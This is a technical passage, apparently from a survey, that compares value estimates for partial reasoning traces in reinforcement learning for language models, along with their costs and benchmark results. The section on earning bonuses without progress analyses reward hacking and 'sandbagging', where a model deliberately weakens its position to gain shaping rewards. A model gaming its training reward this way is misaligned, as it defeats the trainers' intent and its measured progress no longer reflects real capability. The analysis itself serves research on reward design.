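Their success-rate estimate is less convincing. To reduce the effect of chance, they weight each completion by its average negative log-probability per token instead of counting completions equally. This gives more weight to improbable completions. For example, if one correct completion has an average of 0.2 and one wrong completion has 0.4, a plain count gives a success rate of 0.50, while the weighted estimate gives 0.33. The plain count needs no weights because sampling already produces probable completions more often.

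The case for varying the number of rollouts is stronger. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) identifies fixed budgets as the bottleneck in automatic labelling, and the variance formula supports this. For a standard error of 0.10, a prefix with a value of 0.50 needs 25 rollouts, but one with a value of 0.95 needs only five. The trainer doesn't know the value beforehand, so it makes sense to start with a few rollouts and add more where outcomes are mixed.

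A smaller model can also write the rollouts. Xiong and colleagues fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same kind of reasoning data as the model they want to improve. The small model does about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested this with two existing models of these sizes, using a few rollouts from each to predict whether a prefix could still lead to a correct answer. The two models were about equally accurate, but the larger one was much slower. On the hardest maths and science problems, where the small model performs much worse, the larger model still writes its own rollouts.

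The test covers only whether success is still possible, which is what a hard label measures. It doesn't show that the two models succeed equally often, and rollouts from a different model estimate $V^{\mu}$, not $V^{\pi}$. But Xiong and colleagues need only a ranking, because they use the rollouts to choose the better of two candidate steps from the same prefix. They keep a pair if the logarithms of the two success rates differ by more than 0.4, so one rate must be more than about 1.5 times the other.

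With eight rollouts per candidate, this margin still lets through many pairs that differ only by chance. If both candidates have a true value of 0.50 and the trainer uses plain success rates, the pair passes 49% of the time.

### Paying for rollouts once

A trainer can also generate a large set of rollout labels once, train a verifier on them, and then score each later trace in a single pass. With 6,000 completions, the trainer can run one from each of 6,000 prefixes, which gives the verifier more varied examples, or 20 from each of 300 prefixes, which gives it less noisy labels.

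Setlur and colleagues varied the number of complete traces they sampled against the number of rollouts per prefix, and judged the resulting verifiers by how well they guided beam search. Sampling more traces worked better with a small budget, while running more rollouts per prefix worked better with a larger one. They chose 20 rollouts per prefix for their main experiments. The comparison used one 9-billion-parameter model and its best-of-4 prover. The best-of-4 formula magnifies errors at low success rates, which may have made clean labels unusually helpful.

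The choice of prefixes also mattered. Setlur and colleagues looked for traces that reached a promising prefix but ended in a wrong answer, and found the first step after which no rollout succeeded. They then concentrated their rollouts on the prefixes up to that step. This worked better than labelling random traces, especially when they had few traces.

At the other extreme, the trainer runs no extra rollouts. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trains a value model using only the final outcomes of complete solutions, so the compute needed for labelling grows with the number of solutions, not the number of steps in them. In the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, where solutions average four steps, labelling every step takes four times as much compute.

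The outcome of a trace is a single rollout from each of its prefixes, so it is an unbiased but very noisy label for each prefix's value. All the prefixes share that outcome, so the verifier can learn the effect of a step only by comparing many traces. The value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested learn from much the same signal and barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps.

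### A direct comparison with likelihood labels

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare rollout labels with labels from answer probabilities. They label the same 80,000 maths solutions in different ways and train a 4-billion-parameter process reward model, which scores individual steps, on each set.

Their method, contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), measures how much a step raises the probability of the correct answer relative to plausible wrong answers. For a question $q$, a step $s_i$, a correct answer $A$ and $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$, the reward is

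$$r_i = \big[\log p(A \mid q, s_i) - \log p(A \mid q)\big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\log p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i) - \log p(\tilde A_m \mid q)\big].$$

Each log-probability is a per-token average. Lee and colleagues use four wrong answers, either generated by the model or made by simple edits, and average the reward over four wordings of the prompt.

Subtracting the wrong answers' gains removes changes that affect every answer equally. In the divisibility problem, suppose a step makes the model more likely to give any number at all, which raises the log-probabilities of 33, 37 and 41 by 0.5 each. The plain gain for the correct answer is 0.5, but the CPMI reward is zero.

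As written, the formula conditions on the question and one step, but not on the earlier steps. An instruction such as "subtract the overlap from the sum" may carry little information by itself, even if it is essential to the solution. The formula also compares each step with the question alone instead of the previous prefix, so the rewards don't add up to the total change over the trace. CPMI therefore differs from Yoon and colleagues' confidence gain.

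The rollout baseline samples eight completions per prefix from Qwen3-8B-Base, which also supplies the probabilities for CPMI. A second baseline follows Setlur and colleagues by adding the change in a prover's success rate, which it estimates with four rollouts from a small maths model. A hybrid method labels step 1 with rollouts and the other steps with CPMI.

| Labels | AUC | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 | Time | Tokens generated |
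|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.759 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rollouts and prover | 0.757 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2% | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| CPMI | 0.765 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid | 0.766 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Time and tokens are relative to the rollout baseline. The AUC is the chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random incorrect one. ProcessBench tests whether the model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench tests whether it can detect nine kinds of flaw, such as redundancy and inconsistency. The MATH500 column gives the accuracy when the trained model chooses the best of eight solutions to each problem.

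CPMI reduced labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%. The time saving is smaller partly because the model has to score five answers under four prompts, which takes 20 readings per step, and also has to generate the wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues introduced the hybrid because CPMI rewards were noisy for the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer. The hybrid had the best score in every quality column, though often by a small margin. To check that these scores did not come only from the rollouts at step 1, they replaced the CPMI labels of the later steps with random numbers. The AUC fell to 0.379, the ProcessBench score to 18.7 and the PRMBench score to 23.2, so the CPMI labels carry information about the steps.

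An AUC of 0.379 is well below the 0.5 that uninformative scores would give. This may be because the test counts every step after the first error as wrong, so later steps are more likely to be labeled wrong. A model that learned to give early steps lower scores would then do worse than chance.

The contrast with wrong answers was essential. With only the correct answer's gain, the AUC was 0.419 and the ProcessBench score was 15.5. Lee and colleagues call this reward hacking, which seems the wrong term because no model was trained to raise the labels. The result shows that a higher probability for the correct answer is a poor sign that a step is correct, at least when the model reads the step in isolation.

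The evidence that CPMI produces better labels than rollouts is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. Its 2.8-point lead on MATH500 could be due to chance, since an accuracy near 47% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The paper also reports two ProcessBench scores, 34.6 and 39.5, for what appears to be the same CPMI setup. When the process reward model was trained to rank steps against one another, rollout labels scored higher than CPMI labels on ProcessBench, 37.9 to 35.6. On PRMBench, however, CPMI labels scored higher under all three training objectives in the study.

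A more basic limitation is that ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether steps are correct, not whether a label matches the chance of success. When a model usually repairs its mistakes, a flawed prefix can still have a high value, and an accurate estimate of that value counts as an error on ProcessBench. MATH500 tests the choice between finished solutions, which doesn't require accurate values for partial ones. CPMI's better scores therefore don't show that it estimates $V^{\pi}$ better than rollouts do. Testing that would require comparing both sets of labels with success rates from many fresh rollouts.

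### Replacing a pass rate

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses answer likelihoods instead of rollouts to judge whole questions. A proposer model writes questions, and a solver model learns to answer them by searching documents. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewards the proposer for questions of suitable difficulty. It measures difficulty by the solver's pass rate, which requires several full attempts at each question.

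Dr. Free instead rewards questions whose answers depend on combining several passages. It computes

$$g = \ell_{\text{all}} - \max\left(\ell_{\text{none}},\ \ell_{\text{source}},\ \ell_{\text{search}},\ \ell_1,\ \dots,\ \ell_h\right),$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, given the question and some set of passages. For $\ell_{\text{all}}$, the set contains all the intended passages. The other terms test shortcuts, namely no passages at all, the source passage alone, the results of a single search, and each of the $h$ intended passages alone. Only positive values of $g$ earn a reward. If the log-probability is −0.2 with all the passages, −2.5 with none and −0.4 with the most useful single passage, then $g$ is only 0.2, because that one passage nearly settles the answer.

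With a 3-billion-parameter model, 50 proposer updates took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88. Some of this saving may come from another change, since Dr. Free's proposer starts from prepared chains of facts and no longer searches for material. That change also explains why generating the solver's training questions took 1.04 hours instead of 6.30. The whole process, including the solver's training, was 2.56 times as fast.

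The quantity $g$ measures whether the answer depends on the evidence, while a pass rate measures how hard a question is for the current solver, so the likelihood reward is not a lower-compute estimate of the pass rate. The likelihood reward also worked better. When Qian and colleagues kept the prepared chains but went back to rewarding difficulty, average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 37.5% to 34.3%. In samples of 100 questions from each reward, 48 from the difficulty reward could be answered without any documents, compared with 5 from the likelihood reward.

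The choice of scoring model also matters. Qian and colleagues normally replace it with the latest solver after each round. When they kept the original model for the second round, the solver's reward on held-out questions fell from 0.36 to 0.24, compared with a drop of less than 0.01 when they replaced it. They suggest that the proposer had learned to write questions that were easy for the original model.

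### Comparing a model with its earlier self

CPMI and Dr. Free both need a known answer. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps without one, by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a step before and after reinforcement learning. They call the result the progress advantage:

$$\tilde A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

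Here $\pi^*$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model from which training started. Many training methods maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. The best policy under this trade-off is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a) - \tilde V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

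where $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde V$ include the penalty. Training makes a step more probable if its $\tilde Q$ is above $\tilde V$ and less probable if it is below. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the progress advantage. The result also holds for agents whose tools and users respond unpredictably, because $\tilde Q$ already averages over the possible responses.

Suppose training changes the probabilities of the three versions of step 3 in the divisibility problem as follows, with $\beta = 1$:

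| Step 3 | Before training | After training | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count multiples of 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| Count multiples of 24 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| Ignore the overlap | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The average over steps from the trained policy is +0.20, rather than zero as for an ordinary advantage, because $\tilde V$ is the average of $\tilde Q$ minus the penalty. The sum over a trace therefore tends to grow with the trace's length, which is a reason to average over tokens instead.

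The method requires no sampling, only one pass over the trace with each model. If the trained model wrote the trace, the trainer can save its probabilities during generation. The score measures how much better a step is for an ideal policy that balances reward against staying close to the reference. It does not estimate $V^{\pi}$ or the answer-now probability. If training rewarded a certain style as well as correct answers, the score also reflects that style.

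The formula is exact only if training reached the best possible policy. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this for public models. They extend the argument to methods that have no explicit penalty but clip each update, which limits how much the update can gain from changing a step's probability. This extension is weak because clipping compares the model with its state just before the update, so the model can still move far from the reference over thousands of updates.

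The score was useful for choosing between attempts. Oh and colleagues generated eight attempts at each task on four benchmarks for tool-using agents and selected the one with the highest score. The average success rate was 38.8% for a Gemma model and 62.1% for a Qwen model, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random choice, and 33.6% and 54.9% for the best of three trained reward models. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which favours their method, but they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

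The choice of reference can matter a lot, and developers rarely release the exact model from which reinforcement learning started. Oh and colleagues tested the effect of the reference by training a 3-billion-parameter model themselves on two puzzle games. For each of 64 starting positions, they sampled 128 attempts and selected one by its score. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, scoring with the true reference selected a successful attempt every time. Using an earlier version of the model as the reference improved on a random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where the intended move fails one time in five, both references gave similar gains, and even the true one fell far short of a perfect choice.

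## Results when the estimates are used as training rewards

A value estimate is useful for training only if it helps the model learn more. Setlur and colleagues improved Gemma models with step rewards from a trained verifier. Other methods use the estimates directly in reinforcement learning, obtaining them from full rollouts, sampled forced answers or answer-now probabilities.

### Full rollouts

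VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues) modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a value network alongside the model. VinePPO replaces the network's predictions with rollout averages, so a step's advantage is $\hat V_K(s') - \hat V_K(s)$, except at the last step, where the outcome reward replaces $\hat V_K(s')$.

The researchers trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K. Each method sampled 64 responses per training question. VinePPO reached a higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other baselines with both models on both datasets. Its lead over PPO was larger on MATH than on GSM8K. DeepSeekMath 7B reached 42.8% on MATH when trained with PPO.

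Rollouts made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the smaller model are not quite consistent. If each step takes 4.75 times as long but there are only a ninth as many steps, the total time should fall by a factor of about 1.9, unless the early steps were faster than average.

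Raising the number of rollouts in VinePPO, $K$, from 1 to 3 and then 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy each time and shortened the total training time, although each step took longer. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes samples more varied, PPO's training diverged, while VinePPO learned faster than at lower temperatures. VinePPO also doesn't need PPO's value network, which takes 112 gigabytes of GPU memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

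The PPO and VinePPO runs compute advantages with different formulas, although Kazemnejad and colleagues write that the runs differ only in how they estimate values. In the setting that worked best for PPO, its advantage is $R - \hat V(s)$, the trace's own outcome minus the network's prediction. VinePPO doesn't use the trace's own outcome until the last step. In the divisibility problem, the correct step 3 raises the value from 0.50 to 0.90. Even with a perfect value network, PPO's estimate of that step's advantage would have a standard deviation of 0.30, because the trace can still fail. VinePPO's estimate with nine rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.19. Some of VinePPO's improvement may therefore come from averaging over several outcomes instead of from avoiding the network's errors.

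The responses in these runs had at most 1,024 tokens. If steps stay the same length, a trace eight times as long needs about 64 times as many rollout tokens, so the time savings may not carry over to current reasoning models.

### Sampled forced answers

In Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), the method of Qu and colleagues, a trace earns the outcome reward plus a weighted bonus for the progress of each episode:

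$$R + \alpha \sum_{j}\left[V^{\mu}(s_{j+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_j)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the model under forced termination.

The reinforcement-learning version of MRT computes this bonus only implicitly. It cuts a trace after a random number of episodes and samples several completions from that prefix. Half of them continue reasoning and the other half answer immediately. The trainer then compares each completion's reward with the group average. If continuing succeeds with probability $V^{\pi}(s)$ and answering now with probability $P_{\text{now}}(s)$, the completions that continue have an average advantage, before rescaling, of

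$$\tfrac12\left[V^{\pi}(s) - P_{\text{now}}(s)\right],$$

and the forced answers have the opposite. After the plan in the counting problem, where the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, continuing has an average advantage of +0.35. In the multiple-choice example, after the model mentions the exception, they are 0.25 and 0.70, and continuing has an average advantage of −0.225. As described, this procedure teaches the model when to stop. That differs from rewarding each episode for its own progress, which is how Qu and colleagues define the bonus.

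They trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one on 4,000 maths problems and the other on 919 problems from past AIME competitions. This is the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |

Qu and colleagues describe this as two to three times the gain from GRPO. The ratio is correct, but both gains are small, so a slight change in either would shift it considerably. If GRPO had gained half a point more on DeepScaleR, the ratio there would have been 1.4 instead of 2.8.

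MRT was also 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as GRPO. An explicit length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's average to 50.8, so shorter output alone doesn't explain MRT's gain. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that MRT takes more training compute than GRPO but don't say how much more.

*SHAPE*, from April 2026, also samples forced answers, of at most 16 tokens each. The potential $\Phi$ is the share that are correct, and segment $k$ of the trace gets the advantage

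$$A_k = R + \alpha\left[\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.3, and $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The method cuts each trace into segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token, with 8 segments for the smaller models and 16 for the largest. Within a segment, it gives more credit to the tokens where the model was most uncertain.

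The paper compares SHAPE with GRPO and its own runs of MRT. The table shows average accuracy on the same five benchmarks, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets:

| Base model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1 (6,111) | 51.9 (4,632) | 54.7 (4,165) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6 (5,416) | 57.1 (4,238) | 59.4 (3,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 (9,650) | 74.2 (8,295) | 77.5 (7,404) |

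SHAPE produced the highest accuracy for all three models and the shortest responses. Training with eight segments used 1.17 times the computing resources of training with one. Models trained with SHAPE also did better than those trained with GRPO on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, although their training used only maths.

MRT's benefit over GRPO seems to be small and to depend on the set-up. On R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qu and colleagues found that MRT beat GRPO by 1.1 points, while in *SHAPE* it was 0.2 points behind. On DeepScaleR, it led by 0.9 points in the original paper and by 1.5 in *SHAPE*. The two papers used different training problems and response limits, so only the differences within each paper are comparable. MRT shortened responses in both papers.

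*SHAPE* also reinterprets the MRT reward. It gives each segment $R + \alpha\,[R - \Phi(s_k)]$, which compares the final outcome with the potential before the segment and ignores the potential after it. This is closer to Qu and colleagues' implementation than to their definition of progress, but it matches neither exactly. The score of 51.9 therefore comes from this version of MRT and is weak evidence against the original.

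### Probabilities read from the model

Yoon and colleagues turn PACR's confidence gains $C_k$ into rewards in two ways. Sparse-PACR counts how many of a trace's $T$ steps raise the log-probability of the correct answer, and adds that share to the outcome reward:

$$\lambda_1 R + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[C_k > 0].$$

Dense-PACR instead gives each step a return, the discounted sum of its own gain and all later ones:

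$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-k}\,C_j.$$

For each step number, it then rescales the returns of the eight traces in a group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It multiplies the rescaled returns by $\lambda_2$ and adds them to the outcome advantage.

The baseline is Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that leaves out two rescaling steps. All the models trained on MATH problems. The last column shows how much Dense-PACR gained over the baseline on the other four benchmarks when AIME 2024 is left out:

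| Base model | Dr. GRPO | Sparse-PACR | Dense-PACR | Dense gain without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.0 | 52.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 55.3 | 57.6 | +2.1 |

For the two Qwen2.5 models, most of the average gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The smaller model solved three more of them with Dense-PACR than with the baseline, and the larger model solved four more. Yoon and colleagues say they averaged three training runs, but all nine AIME scores for these methods correspond to whole numbers of problems, which averages of three runs usually wouldn't. The improvement for Qwen3-4B is broader, though it comes mainly from an 8.2-point gain on one other benchmark.

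PACR's extra cost is one reading of the answer per step.

In ΔBelief-RL, the method of Auzina and colleagues, each turn of Twenty Questions earns

$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\max(\Delta\text{Belief}_t, 0) + r_{\text{penalty}},$$

where the last term penalises extra turns, repeated questions and invalid ones. The baseline is StarPO, which applies GRPO to whole games. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned models and trained on 1,000 secret words. On 433 new words, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won 24.8% of games, compared with 16.5% for StarPO and 10.0% before reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7%, compared with 24.4% and 13.3%. (Another table in the paper gives 35.7% for the same model.)

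These are the largest gains from any of the read-probability methods, and they carried over to other tasks. In a murder mystery game that the models had not trained on, ΔBelief-RL's single-attempt success rate was 24.5 points higher than StarPO's for the smaller model and 28.5 points higher for the larger one. Twenty Questions may suit this reward unusually well because each reply rules out some possible answers, so the belief can rise gradually, whereas in the counting problem it stays flat until the calculation.

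IG-Search, from Liang and colleagues, gives its bonus only to the tokens of search queries. If $\hat A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole trace, each token of query $t$ gets

$$\hat A + \alpha\,\frac{\widetilde{\text{IG}}_t}{|\mathcal{Q}_t|},$$

where $\widetilde{\text{IG}}_t$ is the information gain after thresholding and scaling, and $|\mathcal{Q}_t|$ is the number of tokens in the query. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks was 43.0%. The strongest baseline with a reward only for whole traces reached 41.4%. GiGPO, which gives step-level credit by comparing traces that pass through the same state, reached 42.1%. IG-Search added about 6.4% to the time per training step.

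This bonus still gives a training signal when every trace in a group fails. GRPO's advantage is then close to zero, even though some of the failed traces may contain better queries than others.

### Earning the bonus without making progress

A model can earn each of these bonuses without getting closer to a solution. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on which tokens receive the credit. A step that lowers the potential can get credit for the later recovery if the trainer adds up all the bonuses in a trace, but not if each step gets only its own bonus.

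Sparse-PACR's bonuses don't cancel when added up, because the reward ignores the size of each change. Suppose nine steps each raise the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.1 and the tenth lowers it by 3.0. The trace ends 2.1 lower than it started but scores 0.9. If instead one step raises the log-probability by 3.0 and nine lower it by 0.05 each, the trace ends 2.55 higher but scores 0.1. The model also controls the number of steps, because a new one starts at each line break or full stop. It could raise its score by adding short sentences that make the answer slightly more likely. This exploit follows from the formula, but Yoon and colleagues don't report seeing it.

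ΔBelief-RL doesn't penalize falls in belief, so in principle a model could earn extra reward by repeatedly lowering and raising its belief. With the paper's settings, a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 earns 0.23, while the penalties for the two turns needed to fall and recover total only 0.10. But the method compares each turn's reward with those for the same turn in other games. The turn that lowers the belief therefore gets no credit for the recovery, so training does little to reinforce the trick. ΔBelief-RL also reduced repeated questions and game length faster than StarPO did, which suggests that the model did not learn this trick.

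A large belief bonus caused a clearer problem. Auzina and colleagues report that training collapsed when the bonus's weight, $\lambda$, was 0.5 or more. Winning a game earns 2, while the change in belief in a single turn can be as large as 24. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a change that large would earn 12, six times the reward for winning. Even at the best setting, $\lambda = 0.1$, it would earn 2.4, still more than winning.

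*SHAPE* argues that MRT's reward encourages "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately moves to a weak position so that it can earn more for recovering. Suppose two correct traces have these potentials before their four segments:

| | Potentials before each segment | Sum of $R - \Phi(s_k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trace | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Trace with a setback | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.2 |

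The trace with a setback earns more in total. With true differences in potential, the intermediate potentials would cancel, and both traces would earn 0.8 if the potential ended at 1. The table shows that the intermediate potentials don't cancel in *SHAPE*'s version of the MRT reward, although the paper says they do.

However, *SHAPE* also says that each segment's advantage goes only to that segment's tokens, so the segment that caused the setback gets no credit for the recovery. The potential $\Phi(s_k)$ is already fixed when the model begins the segment, so subtracting it doesn't change the expected update. On this description, the restated reward should train the model in the same direction as the outcome reward, apart from noise and the effects of clipping. SHAPE's responses were nonetheless much shorter than GRPO's, so either noise and clipping had large effects or the formula leaves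 out something that the code did.

The evidence for sandbagging is how often the potential fell from one segment to the next during training. With MRT this rate was volatile and spiked late in training, while with SHAPE it declined steadily. But each potential is estimated from only eight samples. If two successive prefixes both have a true value of 0.50, the second estimate will be lower than the first 40% of the time. If both have a true value of 0.95, this happens 24% of the time. The rate can therefore drop simply because more prefixes have true values near 0 or 1. The rate also doesn't show whether the falls occurred in traces that later recovered, or whether the model learned to cause them. Sandbagging could explain the spikes, but these data don't establish that it does.

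Dense-PACR has a different weakness, which comes from the end of the trace. If $L_k$ is the log-probability of the correct answer after step $k$, then without discounting the return is

$$G_k = L_T - L_{k-1}.$$

The second term is fixed before the model writes step $k$, so the expected update, before rescaling, is the same as for a reward of $L_T$. The potential is not zero when the reasoning ends, so the model gets extra reward for being confident in the correct answer at that point. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues used this reward alone, their Qwen model was much less accurate when it sampled its answers than when it chose the most likely tokens. PACR keeps the outcome reward, which should limit this effect. Yoon and colleagues tested only the most likely answers, so their results wouldn't show it.

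With discounting, Dense-PACR gives more weight to earlier readings, so a model receives more reward for becoming confident early. It could do this by naming a likely answer at the start, which makes it more likely to repeat that answer after the prompt. The discounted version is also not covered by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which requires the trainer to discount the next potential inside each difference.

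The rescaling creates further distortions. A step can earn the full bonus even when confidence falls, as long as it falls less than in the other traces. For example, returns of −3, −2 and −1 become 0, 0.5 and 1. This contradicts Yoon and colleagues' statement that the rescaling rewards only growth in confidence. Traces that have already ended count as zero, so if one trace continues after the rest have finished, a return of 0.01 also becomes 1. A model could therefore gain from writing longer traces. These effects follow from the formula, and the paper doesn't test for them.

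Yoon and colleagues compared the rescaling with a version that subtracts the average return of the other traces, so that steps with below-average returns are penalized. That version learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy. Auzina and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used differences in belief as rewards. Keeping only the increases worked best, PACR's scaling was nearly as good, and the unmodified differences did noticeably worse. The unmodified differences are the safest form in theory, but their large negative values made training unstable.

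If a trainer computes the potential with the model being trained, the potential changes as the model learns. It is fixed for each prefix at any one update, so the cancellation still works. But over many updates, the model can learn to give higher probabilities to correct answers after the same reasoning. Auzina and colleagues found that beliefs rose more during a game after ΔBelief-RL than before it in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller one. Either better questions or a stronger response to the same replies could explain this result. Measuring beliefs with a frozen copy of the original model would help separate the two explanations. The researchers tried using a slowly updated copy to compute the training reward, and it performed worse, but that version also kept the large negative values.

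The most direct evidence of a model avoiding the task comes from IG-Search, where the model stopped searching under full penalties. Liang and colleagues also warn that the model can exploit the bonus by writing long queries. If the whole bonus were given for every token, the total for a 40-token query would be four times that for a 10-token query that retrieved the same documents. Dividing the bonus by the query's length removes this advantage.

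That division leaves another possible exploit. The information gain includes the effect of the model's own summary of the retrieved documents. A model that remembers the answer can write it in the summary even if the documents are useless, which makes the query look informative. The outcome reward for the trace also includes a term for summaries that contain the correct answer. Comparing the documents without their summaries would prevent this exploit, but it would also stop measuring how well the model can use what it finds.

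SHAPE's length discount can also reduce accuracy. When the paper lowered the minimum of $\gamma_k$ from 0.9 to 0.7, responses on AIME 2024 became about a quarter shorter and accuracy collapsed. At a discount of 0.7, a segment that raises the potential from 0.625 to 0.875 gets a shaping reward of −0.01. The paper concludes that this penalty led the model to cut its reasoning short, and calls the collapse mathematically inevitable. That claim is too strong, because the sign of a single reward doesn't determine which of several possible segments training will favour.

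### What the comparisons can isolate

Most of these comparisons use outcome-only training as the baseline. They show that a complete method worked better than no step rewards, but each method also changes something besides adding an estimate of value:

| Method | Estimate | Main baseline | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Full rollouts | PPO with a value network | Formula for the advantage |
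| MRT | Sampled forced answers | GRPO | Groups that start partway through a trace |
| SHAPE | Sampled forced answers | GRPO and MRT | Cut points, length discount, weights for tokens |
| Dense-PACR | Read log-probability | Dr. GRPO | Discounting, rescaling within groups |
| ΔBelief-RL | Read log-probability | StarPO | Credit for each turn, no penalty for falls |
| IG-Search | Read log-probability | Search agents with other rewards | Random-document baseline, thresholds, credit for queries only |

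Comparing SHAPE with MRT suggests that these other changes matter a lot. Both methods sample forced answers, yet SHAPE beats MRT by 2.3 to 3.3 points, about as much as it beats GRPO (2.6 to 3.8 points). The ablation by Auzina and colleagues also suggests this, since changing only the scaling of the same belief readings made training clearly better or worse.

These studies provide no direct evidence on whether full rollouts or answer-now probabilities make the better training reward, because none of them trains the same model with each while keeping everything else fixed. VinePPO comes closest to a clean comparison of estimators, but it compares rollouts with a value network. Lee and colleagues compared rollout labels with likelihood labels, but they used them to train a process reward model, not the model that writes the solutions.

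A fair test would cut the same traces at the same points and credit each segment only for the change in the estimate over that segment. It would use plain probabilities instead of logarithms to put both estimates on the same scale, and compare the trained models after equal numbers of updates and after equal amounts of compute. Even then, the two rewards would affect training differently. Full rollouts from the base policy can help only by replacing noisier credit estimates, as they do in VinePPO, whereas a bonus from answer-now probabilities changes which steps the update favours. Such a bonus could speed up or slow down learning even if the probabilities were exact.
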